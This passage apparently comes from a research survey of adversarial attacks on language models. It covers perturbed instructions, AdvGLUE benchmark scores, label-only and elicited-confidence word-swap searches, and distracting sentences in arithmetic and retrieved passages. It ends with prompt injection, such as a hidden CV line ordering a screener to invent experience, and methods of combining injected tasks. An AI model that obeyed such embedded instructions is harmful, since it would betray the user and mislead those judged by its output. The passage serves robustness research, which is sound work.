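An aligned model also reads an instruction, which an attacker can change while leaving the review or passage alone. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first released as PromptBench, used seven older attacks in this way. TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK replaced words in the instruction, and other attacks introduced typos or added material such as "and true is true" at the end. The researchers measured the relative loss in performance:

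drop rate = 1 − (score with the altered instruction / score with the original instruction).

The drop rate is measured relative to the original score, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a drop rate of 25%. The average drop rate was 69% for Vicuna, 51% for Llama 2's chat model, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. Word-level attacks had the highest average drop rates, at 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BERT-ATTACK, while the two attacks that added text averaged 11% and 12%. Putting three solved examples in the prompt reduced the average drop rate from about 33% to 21%.

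Only GPT-4's result comes from a fixed set. The researchers searched for new altered instructions for each of the other models, but querying GPT-4 that often was too expensive, so they gave it the instructions built against ChatGPT. They acknowledge that GPT-4's low drop rate may be due to the attacks transferring poorly between models. When they tested two smaller instruction-tuned models with the instructions BERT-ATTACK had produced against ChatGPT, the drop rates were only 5% and 8%.

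GPT-4 lost more performance than ChatGPT on two of the old tasks. Its drop rate was 24% on sentiment analysis, compared with 17% for ChatGPT, and 27% on SQuAD questions, compared with 22%. This contradicts the paper's statement that GPT-4 was more robust on every task, although the results varied so much between instructions that neither difference is reliable. GPT-4's average drop was 8% because it lost almost nothing on tasks such as translation and mathematics.

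*PromptBench* (2023), a software library for such tests, likewise reports that every model was vulnerable to altered instructions and that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most robust. One advantage of altering the instruction instead of the text is that the review's correct label can't change, but that label might no longer be the right answer to the altered instruction. At least 85% of the people whom Zhu and colleagues surveyed found the altered instructions acceptable, so some of the instructions may not have been.

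### Distractor sentences from SQuAD

There is much less evidence on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. AdvGLUE includes some examples based on them, and *DecodingTrust* reports that GPT-4 got none of these wrong and GPT-3.5 got 10.52% wrong. The sample may be tiny, since two errors in 19 examples would give about 10.52%. The task was also probably easier, because AdvGLUE's closest task shows the model one sentence and asks whether it answers the question, whereas Jia and Liang's systems had to choose between the distractor and the true answer in the same passage. GPT-4's result therefore doesn't show that it would ignore a distractor in a passage.

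Even a good score on the original adversarial passages would be weak evidence about alignment, because trained systems could largely handle them by 2021. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports that ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, had an F1 score of 94.4 on ordinary passages, 89.0 on AddOneSent and 85.0 on AddSent after fine-tuning on SQuAD's questions alone. Those scores are far above the 2017 systems' averages, and on AddOneSent ELECTRA almost matched human readers. It had no training from human feedback or in following instructions.

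### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) included AdvGLUE's 576 public examples and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++ in a large collection of safety tests, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o was susceptible to adversarial attacks. AdvGLUE contains altered reviews and sentence pairs, although the paper describes it as a set of "jailbreak prompts", which are prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules. Because of what AdvGLUE contains, a low score is evidence about task performance and has no direct bearing on harmful output. The paper's score is accuracy on the altered texts alone.

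*aiXamine* (August 2026) reports newer results. The table compares some of them with ChatGPT's results from February 2023, which are converted from error rates to accuracy. The last column gives the percentage correct over all 576 examples, calculated from the scores on each task.

| Model | Sentiment | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 60.1 | 82.1 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 68.2 |
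| Claude-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.1 | 52.1 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 70.8 |
| Claude-4.5 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 53.7 | 82.4 | 88.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.5 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 91.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.1 | 78.2 | 51.2 | 80.4 | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.2 | 83.3 | 66.9 | 87.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |

Progress over three years looks surprisingly small. Claude-4.5 got 412 of the 576 examples right, 19 more than ChatGPT had in 2023. On sentiment, even the best of these models misclassified nearly a third of the sentences. Taken at face value, these scores are evidence against the claim that word-level attacks have had limited success on aligned models.

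But these figures are hard to interpret without the models' scores on clean examples. Claude-4.5 was 14 points less accurate than the 2023 ChatGPT on MNLI, but it probably doesn't understand sentences less well. Each study used its own prompts, and Wang, Hu and colleagues processed some of the models' answers by hand. A cautious model might also choose "neutral" for sentence pairs that the annotators considered entailed, with or without an attack. Humans checked AdvGLUE's examples, so bad labels are unlikely to explain all the errors on sentiment. Some of the weakness is probably real, but the scores don't show how much.

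The AdvGLUE++ scores in the same edition have a more obvious problem, which is that the RTE labels are probably unsound. All eight of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen3.5 models scored between 41.9% and 45.7% on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%. Models of such different ability are unlikely to all score in so narrow a range below chance if the labels are sound. On sentiment, they scored between 66.4% and 78.5%, and each did better than it had on AdvGLUE, as GPT-4 had in 2023.

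Even with a fixed test set, a model's score can depend on how it generates its answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) compared deterministic generation, which always gives the same output for a prompt, with random sampling. On GLUE tasks, DeepSeek's robustness ratio was between 0.76 and 0.81 with deterministic generation and between 0.85 and 0.93 with sampling. GPT-3.5's ratio with sampling was between 0.84 and 0.91, so the generation method made more difference than the choice between these two models. Small gaps between models tested in different studies are therefore hard to interpret unless the studies used the same generation settings.

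### From a transfer score to robustness

Counting errors that a model would make even without the attack is the easiest problem to fix. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5 got 42.3% of the altered MNLI pairs wrong, but it also got 31.9% of the originals wrong, so about three quarters of the error rate was there before the attack. *DecodingTrust* still reports the share of altered texts answered wrongly as the attack success rate, as the ChatGPT study does.

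The remedy is to test each altered text alongside its own original. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) does this in a study of compressed language models, with AdvGLUE++ and the corresponding GLUE tasks. If *f* is the model, *x*_*i* an original text, *x*_*i*^adv its altered version and *y*_*i* the correct answer, the drop over *N* pairs is

Δ = (1/*N*) Σ ( 1[*f*(*x*_*i*) = *y*_*i*] − 1[*f*(*x*_*i*^adv) = *y*_*i*] ),

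where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A pair adds 1 to the sum if the alteration breaks a correct answer, and subtracts 1 if it happens to repair a wrong one. These can cancel out. In an invented test with 1,000 pairs, a drop of 8 points could mean 80 broken answers and no repairs, or 150 broken and 70 repaired. GPT-4's gain of 0.3 points on QQP therefore doesn't prove that the attacks left its answers unchanged. The broken and repaired answers need separate counts.

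Public test sets may also be in a model's training data. Wang, Hu and colleagues warned that ChatGPT might have trained on all of GLUE, the source of AdvGLUE's original texts. Training on the originals would raise a model's clean score and could make the drop look larger, but it might also help with the altered versions, which often differ by only a word or two. Training on AdvGLUE itself would raise the adversarial score and make the drop look smaller. GPT-4's knowledge mostly ended in September 2021, before AdvGLUE appeared that November, but developers of later models could easily have collected the public development set with its answers.

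The 2026 scores suggest that memorised answers have not helped much so far. A model that remembered the answers to the 148 film-review sentences would not get a third of them wrong. Contamination could still have raised some scores by a few points, enough to change the order of the models in the table.

A newly built test set avoids this problem, at least until it becomes training data too. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) built new distractor paragraphs for questions that require the reader to combine several facts. Adding four of these paragraphs lowered GPT-4's F1 score by 14 points, and all the other models tested lost accuracy too. GPT-4 had helped generate the material, which shows that a model can help produce text that misleads it. The 14-point loss is larger than GPT-4's 9.4-point loss on AdvGLUE, but the tasks and scores are too different for a direct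 comparison.

The selection of examples is the harder problem, because neither clean controls nor new source texts remove the bias it creates. AdvGLUE contains only examples that fooled BERT and RoBERTa models, so a model with as many faults in different places would do well on it. This bias favours the aligned model in any comparison with BERT's relatives, and it grows as newer models have less in common with the attacked models. AdvGLUE++ targets small aligned models, which are more similar to the newer ones, but a search that never queries GPT-4 or Claude can find faults specific to them only by luck. A low error rate on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but an error is good evidence of a fault if the example is valid and the model answered the unaltered version correctly.

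## Word changes searched for directly against large language models

An attack that queries the target during its search can find errors that a fixed test set misses. TextFooler did this to BERT, but it needed a confidence score with every answer and queries that cost almost nothing. Large language models can lack these conditions and introduce other problems, each of which hinders a different part of the search. A model told to classify a review may return only the word "negative", without a confidence score. Its provider may charge for each query, its answer may change when the query is repeated, and its accuracy depends on the wording of the instruction.

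| Step in a TextFooler-style search | What the step needs | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the model is right before the attack | A fixed task and set of labels | The wording of the instruction |
| Delete each word to see which ones matter | A score | Replies that contain only a label |
| Keep the synonym that lowers confidence most | A score | Replies that contain only a label |
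| Try many synonyms for many words | Cheap queries | Charges and limits on use |
| Stop when the answer changes | The same answer to the same text | Random output |

### What the search loses

In the earlier invented review, "The plot is dull and the acting feels lifeless," deleting "lifeless" changed the label, so a search using only labels would still find that word. It would not show that "dull" matters more than "plot", because deleting either word leaves the label negative. It would also give no reason to replace "lifeless" with "inanimate" rather than "soulless", since neither changes the label by itself. The attacks in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) still need scores to choose between such replacements.

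Attacks that see only labels tend to start by swapping many words at random until the label changes. They then restore original words and look for closer synonyms while keeping the label wrong. One such attack from 2020 had success rates above 90% on trained classifiers, but this method can take many queries.

The number of queries an attack needs matters more when the attacker pays for them. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT. At 215 words per review, attacking one review would take about 244,000 words of input, not counting the instruction. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add in *LBA* that sending many nearly identical inputs may expose the attacker.

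Random output can also make a useless search look successful. If a model misclassifies a review 2% of the time by chance, a search that makes up to 40 queries and stops at the first wrong answer has a 55% chance of success (1 − 0.98^40), even if none of its synonyms has any effect. *JevAdvBench* (2026) uses a noise floor in its scoring to allow for this variation. Researchers can also reduce the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, close to zero.

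The wording of the instruction given to a general model can change an attack's success rate as much as the choice of attack. Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, ran the same attack on textual entailment with several instructions. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attack succeeded 50.6% of the time with a plain description of the task and 93.6% of the time when the description included solved examples. Against GPT-3.5, adding examples lowered the success rate from 49.3% to 39.8%.

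### Asking the model how confident it is

Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, replaced the missing score by asking the model for it. Their first prompt asks for several guesses at the label, 20 for reviews and news stories and six for a set of yes-or-no questions. A second prompt asks how confident the model is in each guess, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". The program gives each label points for every guess, with more points for more confident ones. If α_*c* is the total for label *c*, the score is

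μ_*c* = α_*c* / Σ_*j* α_*j*.

If "positive" has 12 points and "negative" has 4, for example, the score for "positive" is 0.75.

The rest of the attack resembles TextFooler without the ranking step. It picks up to five words at random, tries near-synonyms for each and keeps a substitution if it lowers the score of the model's current answer. The altered text's similarity to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, must stay above 0.84. In one example, a review called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and Llama 3 correctly judged it positive. Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score for "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33. Changing "look" to "heed" then raised it to 0.78, and the model's answer changed to negative.

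Formento and colleagues attacked two small open chat models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 500 texts per task at near-zero temperature. They compared their method with two label-only attacks that work backwards, TextHoaxer and SSPAttack. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Elicited confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, film reviews (SST-2) | 90.6 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 19.7 |
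| Llama 3, AG's News | 61.6 | 19.4 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3, yes-or-no questions | 60.2 | 24.7 | 29.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral, film reviews (SST-2) | 87.9 | 16.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Mistral, AG's News | 66.0 | 26.4 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
| Mistral, yes-or-no questions | 59.9 | 26.2 | 31.0 | 39.3 |

The elicited score helped in every row, although the gain over TextHoaxer on Mistral's film reviews is too small to be reliable with 500 texts. The highest rates, on the yes-or-no questions, are the least informative. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a model with 60% accuracy probably guessed many of its correct answers, and a small change could easily overturn them. A poor synonym can also change the true answer, because these are questions of fact.

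Formento and colleagues report that their attack needs fewer queries than the alternatives, but this holds mainly for successful attacks. On film reviews with Llama 3 as the target, their successful attacks averaged 25.6 queries and SSPAttack's averaged 83.0. Over all attacked texts, their attack averaged 21.8 queries and SSPAttack 11.1. Dividing these overall averages by the success rates gives about 110 queries per error found for both attacks.

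The same averages imply that SSPAttack stopped after three or four queries on most of the film reviews where it failed, presumably because its random swaps never changed the label. Its 9.7% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well Llama 3 would resist a persistent search.

On about 100 film reviews, raising the number of synonyms tried per word from one to 50 increased the attack's success rate against Llama 3 from 8.2% to 32.6%, and the average number of queries from 4.5 to 62. Elicited confidence could also restore TextFooler's ranking step, in which the program first deletes each word and records the change in confidence. Adding this step raised the success rate from 19.7% to 28.3% on the full set of film reviews, and from 38.3% to 49.6% for Mistral on news.

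The researchers repeated the main experiment at a temperature of 0.7. The elicitation attack's success rate rose in all six cases, most of all for Mistral on news, where it went from 38.3% to 78.4%. SSPAttack's rate fell on film reviews and news. Chance errors probably explain some of the elicitation attack's increase, because it can stop at the first wrong answer, while SSPAttack needs the answer to stay wrong as it restores the original words. Asking the model to classify each successful text several more times would show how many of the errors persist.

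### GPT-4o under the same attack

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was harder to fool. Formento and colleagues tested it with SSPAttack, with their own attack and with a larger version of their own attack. The larger version ranked the words first, tried 50 synonyms for each and could change up to 10 words in a film review or 20 in a news story. The paper doesn't give the number of texts, but every percentage fits a sample of 100 per task.

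| Task | SSPAttack | Elicited confidence | Larger version | Queries per success, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 5.3% | 14.6% | 28.4% | 108 |
| AG's News | 1.1% | 9.2% | 14.8% | 412 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 20.0% | 29.7% | 36.8% | 40 |

On film reviews, the success rate rose from 5% to 28% with no change in the model. The rate for the larger version is also imprecise. If the sample was 100 reviews, the attack turned 27 of 95 correct answers into errors, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 38%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the unaltered reviews was 94%, 96% and 95% in the three runs, which suggests that some of its answers varied even without an attack.

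Adding more synonyms and queries might raise these rates further, but the larger version already took almost 26 hours on the news stories. It used the settings that worked best in the researchers' tests on Llama 3, and they did not tune it for GPT-4o.

### Having the model rewrite the text

Xu and colleagues had the target model attack itself instead of searching word by word. Their prompt gives the model a text and its correct label, then asks for a new version that keeps the meaning but that the model would classify differently. The prompt also specifies one of nine kinds of change, such as typos, synonyms, added neutral words, paraphrases or a meaningless user name at the end. The program tries all nine and succeeds if the model misclassifies any of the new versions. This takes at most about 19 queries per text.

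An automatic filter rejects versions that differ too much from the original. Character and word changes may affect at most 15% of the words, and every version must be about as similar to its original as AdvGLUE's examples are on average, as measured by BERTScore. The researchers tested the attack on the five GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE covers. When the prompt included five examples of the requested change, the attack succeeded against GPT-3.5 on 75.2% of film-review sentences and averaged 48.3% across the five tasks.

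Very little of this success came from synonyms. The table gives success rates on film reviews for each kind of change used alone.

| Requested change | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Replace up to two words with synonyms | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Delete up to two unimportant words | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Add up to two neutral words | 21.7% | 33.7% |
| Add a meaningless user name | 22.4% | 25.8% |
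| Paraphrase the sentence | 10.4% | 39.2% |
| Change the sentence structure | 17.6% | 48.9% |

The synonym result is limited evidence that word-level attacks fail on GPT-3.5, because the model proposed only one version per text and received no feedback on it. BERT also remained fairly accurate when Jin and colleagues chose the words to replace at random. Formento and colleagues repeated the synonym request up to twenty times per text and still succeeded only 0.3% to 3.6% of the time on Llama 3 and Mistral, while their guided search reached 18% to 46% on the same models. The models were evidently vulnerable to word substitutions but poor at proposing effective ones.

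Some of the other changes are clearly valid. One reviewer complained that a film felt as long as a sled race lasting days, writing "this just felt like it did". Adding "simply" after "just" made GPT-3.5 classify the review as positive. The paraphrases are harder to trust because the prompt asks for a text that belongs under a different label, and changing the review's meaning is one way to produce it.

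The transfer results give some reason to suspect that the attack changed the correct labels of some texts. Texts that GPT-3.5 wrote to fool itself also fooled the smaller Llama 2 model 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 50.8% for that model's own texts. An attack fitted to one model should usually work best on that model. GPT-3.5 may simply write better adversarial texts. When Llama 2 was given the five examples, it often copied the arrow between the original and altered sentences into its answer, and the filter rejected the result. But a text also fools many models at once if its correct label has changed.

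*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) supports the first explanation. It uses language models to write and revise attacks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and concludes that success depends heavily on how capable the attacker's model is. It also uses a language model to check similarity, and recommends GPT-4o for this.

### Low rates with full access, and from a failed test

Attacks can have low success rates even when the attacker has access to the model's scores. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models on five classification datasets and attacked them with white-box access. Their attack repeatedly replaces a word with the near-synonym that moves the text's internal representation furthest in the direction that increases the model's error. It succeeded only 11% to 27% of the time against the two Llama models, while its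 success rates against the smaller T5 models were often above 80%.

These Llama models were fine-tuned to classify text, so the result has no direct bearing on alignment. It may not show that they were robust either. In 2025 tests by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, TextFooler, which uses no gradients, turned 94% of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5's correct answers on SST-2 into errors. Qwen2.5 is a different model from Llama, but it too is generative and was fine-tuned to classify text. The gap between the two results is wide enough to suggest that the gradient-based search missed many errors.

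The paper's figures also warrant some caution. It reports two different success rates for the largest T5 model on IMDB, 66.0% and 47.5%, and the 66.0% is identical to the rate for a separate, instruction-tuned model.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports the lowest success rates: 0% for TextFooler against Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, and 0% for BERT-ATTACK against RoBERTa. It describes both models as remarkably resilient. The RoBERTa test used 20 texts, of which the model got seven right, and all seven attacks failed. Even an attack with a true success rate of 35% would fail seven times in a row about one time in twenty.

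The test also appears to have gone wrong. BERT got only 48% of the film-review sentences right before the attack, about the same as guessing, when a properly trained BERT gets over 90%. RoBERTa was supposed to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, but its inputs averaged under nine words. No attack can succeed against a model that gives the same answer to every input, so zero successes could mean either that a model was robust or that it ignored its input. Gidatkar and colleagues did not test any aligned chat models.

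### Label-only searches in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks are designed to get more information from each label. Guo and colleagues begin with a randomly altered text that the model already misclassifies. Their program then changes one word at a time and counts how often a change at each position occurs in a text that the model mislabels. It uses these counts, in place of TextFooler's importance scores, to choose the next text to query. The program can also return to a position and try another synonym, unlike a search that fixes one word and moves on. They tested it on six models, including BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-4o, and report better results than earlier label-only attacks on every measure.

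*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead and looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that is enough to preserve the model's answer. It keeps a candidate group unchanged, alters the other words at random and checks how often the label stays the same. In one film-review sentence, keeping "great" and "character" together preserved the label, while keeping "great" alone did not. The attack then replaces the words in the pivot set with near-synonyms. It is limited to 100 queries per text, less than a tenth of what TextFooler used on an average IMDB review.

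Liang and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B with word swaps both after fine-tuning and in a zero-shot setting, where the model only receives an instruction. They describe the zero-shot models as highly vulnerable and the fine-tuned ones as more robust, so at least this model had the weakness before fine-tuning. But Qwen2.5-1.5B is very small by current standards, and a model that is unsure of the task is easier to push to the wrong answer.

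*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) tests attacks on a wider range of commercial models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-V3, and covers tasks in which a text can have several labels.

*JevAdvBench* provides the clearest recent support for the claim that adversarial attacks have limited success on aligned language models. It tested a decision model called Jev, attacking only questions that Jev had first answered correctly, and reports that synonym swaps, distractor sentences and search-based attacks "barely move" Jev's answers. Jev is a specialised model, so this result may not extend to general chat models.

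### Why the rates differ from those on fixed sets

Adaptive attacks generally have higher success rates than fixed sets of examples. On film reviews, Xu and colleagues' own attack made GPT-3.5 fail on 75.2% of the texts, compared with 33.0% for AdvGLUE and 5.2% for AdvGLUE++. They say this is mainly because the older examples target other models and so miss errors specific to GPT-3.5.

Other differences between the tests widen the gap. The new attack had nine chances to fool the model on each text, and its most successful single instruction reached only 48.9%. Xu and colleagues also applied their 15% limit on changed words to AdvGLUE++. They replaced any example over the limit with its original text, which counted as a failed attack. The 5.2% figure is therefore partly a result of this filter.

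GPT-4o was fooled much less often than trained classifiers, but the attacks were different. The larger elicitation attack succeeded on 28.4% of film reviews against GPT-4o, while TextFooler succeeded on 93% against BERT in Wang, Xiao and colleagues' tests. TextFooler had exact scores and no fixed limit on the number of words it could change. A fair comparison would run the same attack on both models with the same limits and number of queries. Guo and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both use this design, on targets that include BERT and larger models.

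Because the checks were automatic, the number of valid errors is uncertain. Formento and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.84, a much looser threshold than the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose after consulting human raters. One successful text changed "folks who know their way around a submarine" to "males who know their routes around a submarine", which is odd but no less favorable to the film. The same text also changed "good enough" to "appropriate enough", which is weaker praise. If people accepted only half of the 27 altered reviews that fooled GPT-4o, the success rate would fall from 28% to about 14%. That would still leave about a dozen valid errors in fewer than 100 reviews, each found with roughly a hundred queries.

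## Added sentences in what large language models read

Like the question-answering systems that Jia and Liang tested, large language models can make mistakes when a document contains irrelevant or misleading material. They also face a new danger because a document can contain instructions addressed to the model, such as an order to label a spam message as genuine. A language model may obey the order because alignment training teaches it to follow instructions, whereas a trained classifier processes the order only as more text to classify.

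### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the task is to find Jessica's age. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

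The researchers started from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Their templates varied the topic of the added sentence, whether it mentioned a person from the problem, and whether its number was similar in size to the numbers in the problem. This produced 58,052 altered problems, of which they tested 4,000. They checked by hand that the sentences were acceptable English and did not affect the solution.

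The tests used Codex, which belongs to the GPT-3 family, and a version of GPT-3.5 trained with human feedback. One prompt showed the model an example worked out step by step, and another showed it how to split a problem into smaller questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and prompt | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence | Solved with every sentence tried |
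|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, step by step | 95.0 | 72.4 | 6.0 |
| Codex, smaller questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 80.0 | 68.4 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5, smaller questions | 81.0 | 76.3 | 5.0 |

The last column resembles robust accuracy but covers only about 40 versions of each problem. It is a strict measure, since a model that solved each version 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve all 40 versions of only 13% of the problems.

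Codex's losses may be partly due to how the researchers chose the problems. With the step-by-step prompt, it solved 95.0% of the chosen problems but 60.3% of ordinary problems from the same source. It may have solved some of the chosen problems by luck, and almost any change to their text could then have produced a wrong answer.

Some added sentences did more damage than others, which the choice of problems can't explain. With the step-by-step prompt, Codex solved 80.7% of the problems when the added sentence was off-topic and 63.1% when it was on-topic. Sentences that mentioned someone from the problem were also more harmful. In one problem, Maria buys a bar of soap every two months, and the added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. One answer used ten months as the interval between bars of soap and gave her yearly spending as $960 instead of $48. As with Jia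 and Liang's sentences, the added text was more distracting when it resembled the useful text.

Shi and colleagues did not measure how well people solve the altered problems. They cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made some children and even adults less accurate, so people might also have gotten some of the altered problems wrong.

Unlike the 2017 systems, language models can follow instructions, which helps somewhat against distractors. Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score with the step-by-step prompt from 72.4% to 77.8%. Generating 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%.

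Later work found the same weakness in newer models. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated arithmetic problems from diagrams of the reasoning they require, which let them control exactly where the irrelevant material went. This material led models to choose the wrong steps and make calculation mistakes. Training on strong distractors improved performance even on problems unlike the training problems. This is more encouraging than the early experiments on SQuAD, where a retrained system mostly learned to ignore the last sentence of the passage.

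### The same sentence added to any problem

Shi and colleagues wrote their sentences to fit each problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would mislead a model when added to any mathematics problem, much as Wallace and colleagues had looked for triggers. They targeted reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Querying these models repeatedly is slow and expensive, so the researchers ran their search, CatAttack, on the cheaper DeepSeek V3 and then tried the sentences it found on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

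GPT-4o proposed additions to each problem and revised them for up to 20 rounds, while another model judged whether V3's answer was wrong. Starting from 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, the search found 574 altered versions that V3 got wrong, and R1 also got 114 of those wrong.

The researchers then read the altered problems that R1 had failed. Only 60% still had the same meaning as the original, and in about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from a person's. That leaves roughly 55 real errors, or about 10% of the 574 versions that V3 had failed. Asking a model to add text without changing the problem did not ensure that the correct answer stayed the same, so these examples needed human checks as much as the synonym swaps did.

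The researchers took three additions from the successful attacks, choosing ones that did not depend on the problem. The additions were advice to save part of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. The researchers tested them on 225 problems. R1 was wrong 1.5% of the time without an addition, and the combined rate for the three additions was 4.5%. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the combined rate was 8.0%, or 2.83 times its normal error rate.

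The combined rate counts a success if any of the three additions leads to a wrong answer, so the attack has three chances on each problem. If R1 made errors at random 1.5% of the time and the additions had no effect, at least one of three answers would be wrong in 4.4% of cases (1 − 0.985³). The same calculation for the smaller model gives about 8%. Errors tend to recur on the same difficult problems, which would lower these figures, so the additions may still have had an effect, but the threefold increase is weak evidence of one.

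The results for single additions are easier to interpret. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, and the advice about saving multiplied it by 1.7. The remark about cats appears to have had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's error rate by about a quarter, although according to the abstract it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. These figures are from the March 2025 version of the paper, which Rajeev and colleagues revised in July. At such low error rates, a doubling adds only three or four errors per run of 225 problems.

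### Misleading passages in retrieved documents

Many question-answering services first search a collection of documents and then give the passages they find to a language model, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation. The search often returns passages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly such a passage misleads a model. They gave the model a question *q* and an irrelevant passage *p*, and told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

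DE_*q*(*p*) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*).

Some passages came from Wikipedia searches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote others, which discussed a related subject, described a hypothetical case, or mentioned a wrong answer while denying it or calling it uncertain. An automatic check removed passages that stated or implied the true answer.

The researchers called a passage hard if its distracting effect was above 0.8 and weak if it was below 0.2. They then gave seven instruction-tuned models a passage containing the answer, either alone or next to a distracting passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the answer passage alone, then the percentage points lost when a distracting passage was added. The results are for one question collection, averaged over both orders of the passages.

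| Model | Correct passage only | Points lost, hard distractor | Points lost, weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 11.5 | 5.4 |

Hard distractors lowered the models' scores by about 6 to 11 points. The 2017 systems lost about 29 points to distractor sentences chosen without querying them, so the large language models look much more resistant. However, Amiraz and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared anywhere in it. A reply that gave both the true answer and the false one would pass, which may make the losses look smaller than they were.

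One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage says that many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B answered with that film. This is another case of overstability, since the model responded to a denial much as it would have to an assertion.

The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B is almost unaffected by irrelevant text but can be misled by text that resembles an answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), irrelevant or random text slightly lowered the score that other models gave to the correct next word, but this model was an exception. In Amiraz and colleagues' test, a weak distractor lowered its test score by half a point, and a hard one lowered it by 6.7 points.

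Passages that distracted one model also tended to distract the others, as Jia and Liang's sentences did. Stronger search systems may make the problem worse, because the irrelevant passages they returned were more distracting. Fine-tuning on hard distractors helped the small Llama-3.2-3B both with and without a correct passage in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, it helped most when the correct passage was missing. When it was present, training on ordinary search results worked slightly better on most of the question collections.

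### Instructions inside the text to be classified

Unlike a distractor, an embedded instruction can work without resembling useful information. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a prompt injection attack as a change to the data that makes a model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. For example, a job applicant could add a line of white text to a CV telling a screening program to report experience the applicant doesn't have.

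In their notation, slightly simplified, the user's instruction is *s* and the text to be processed is *x*. A language model *f* normally receives the two joined together, *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). The attacker can't change *s*, but replaces *x* with

*x̃* = A(*x*, *s*′, *x*′),

where *s*′ is the attacker's instruction, *x*′ is any data that goes with it, and A is the method of combining them. The simplest method adds the attacker's task to the end of the text. Others first insert a formatting break, a claim that the earlier instruction no longer applies, or a false sign that the user's task is complete. The strongest method in the tests combined all of these.

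Liu and colleagues used seven tasks, including sentiment analysis of film reviews and detection of spam text messages. Each could be the user's task or the attacker's, which gave 49 combinations, and they tested each combination on 100 pairs of texts. When both tasks were sentiment analysis, the attacker's review had the opposite label to the user's. When both were spam detection, the user's message was always spam and the attacker's was always genuine, so the attack succeeded if the model called the spam message genuine.

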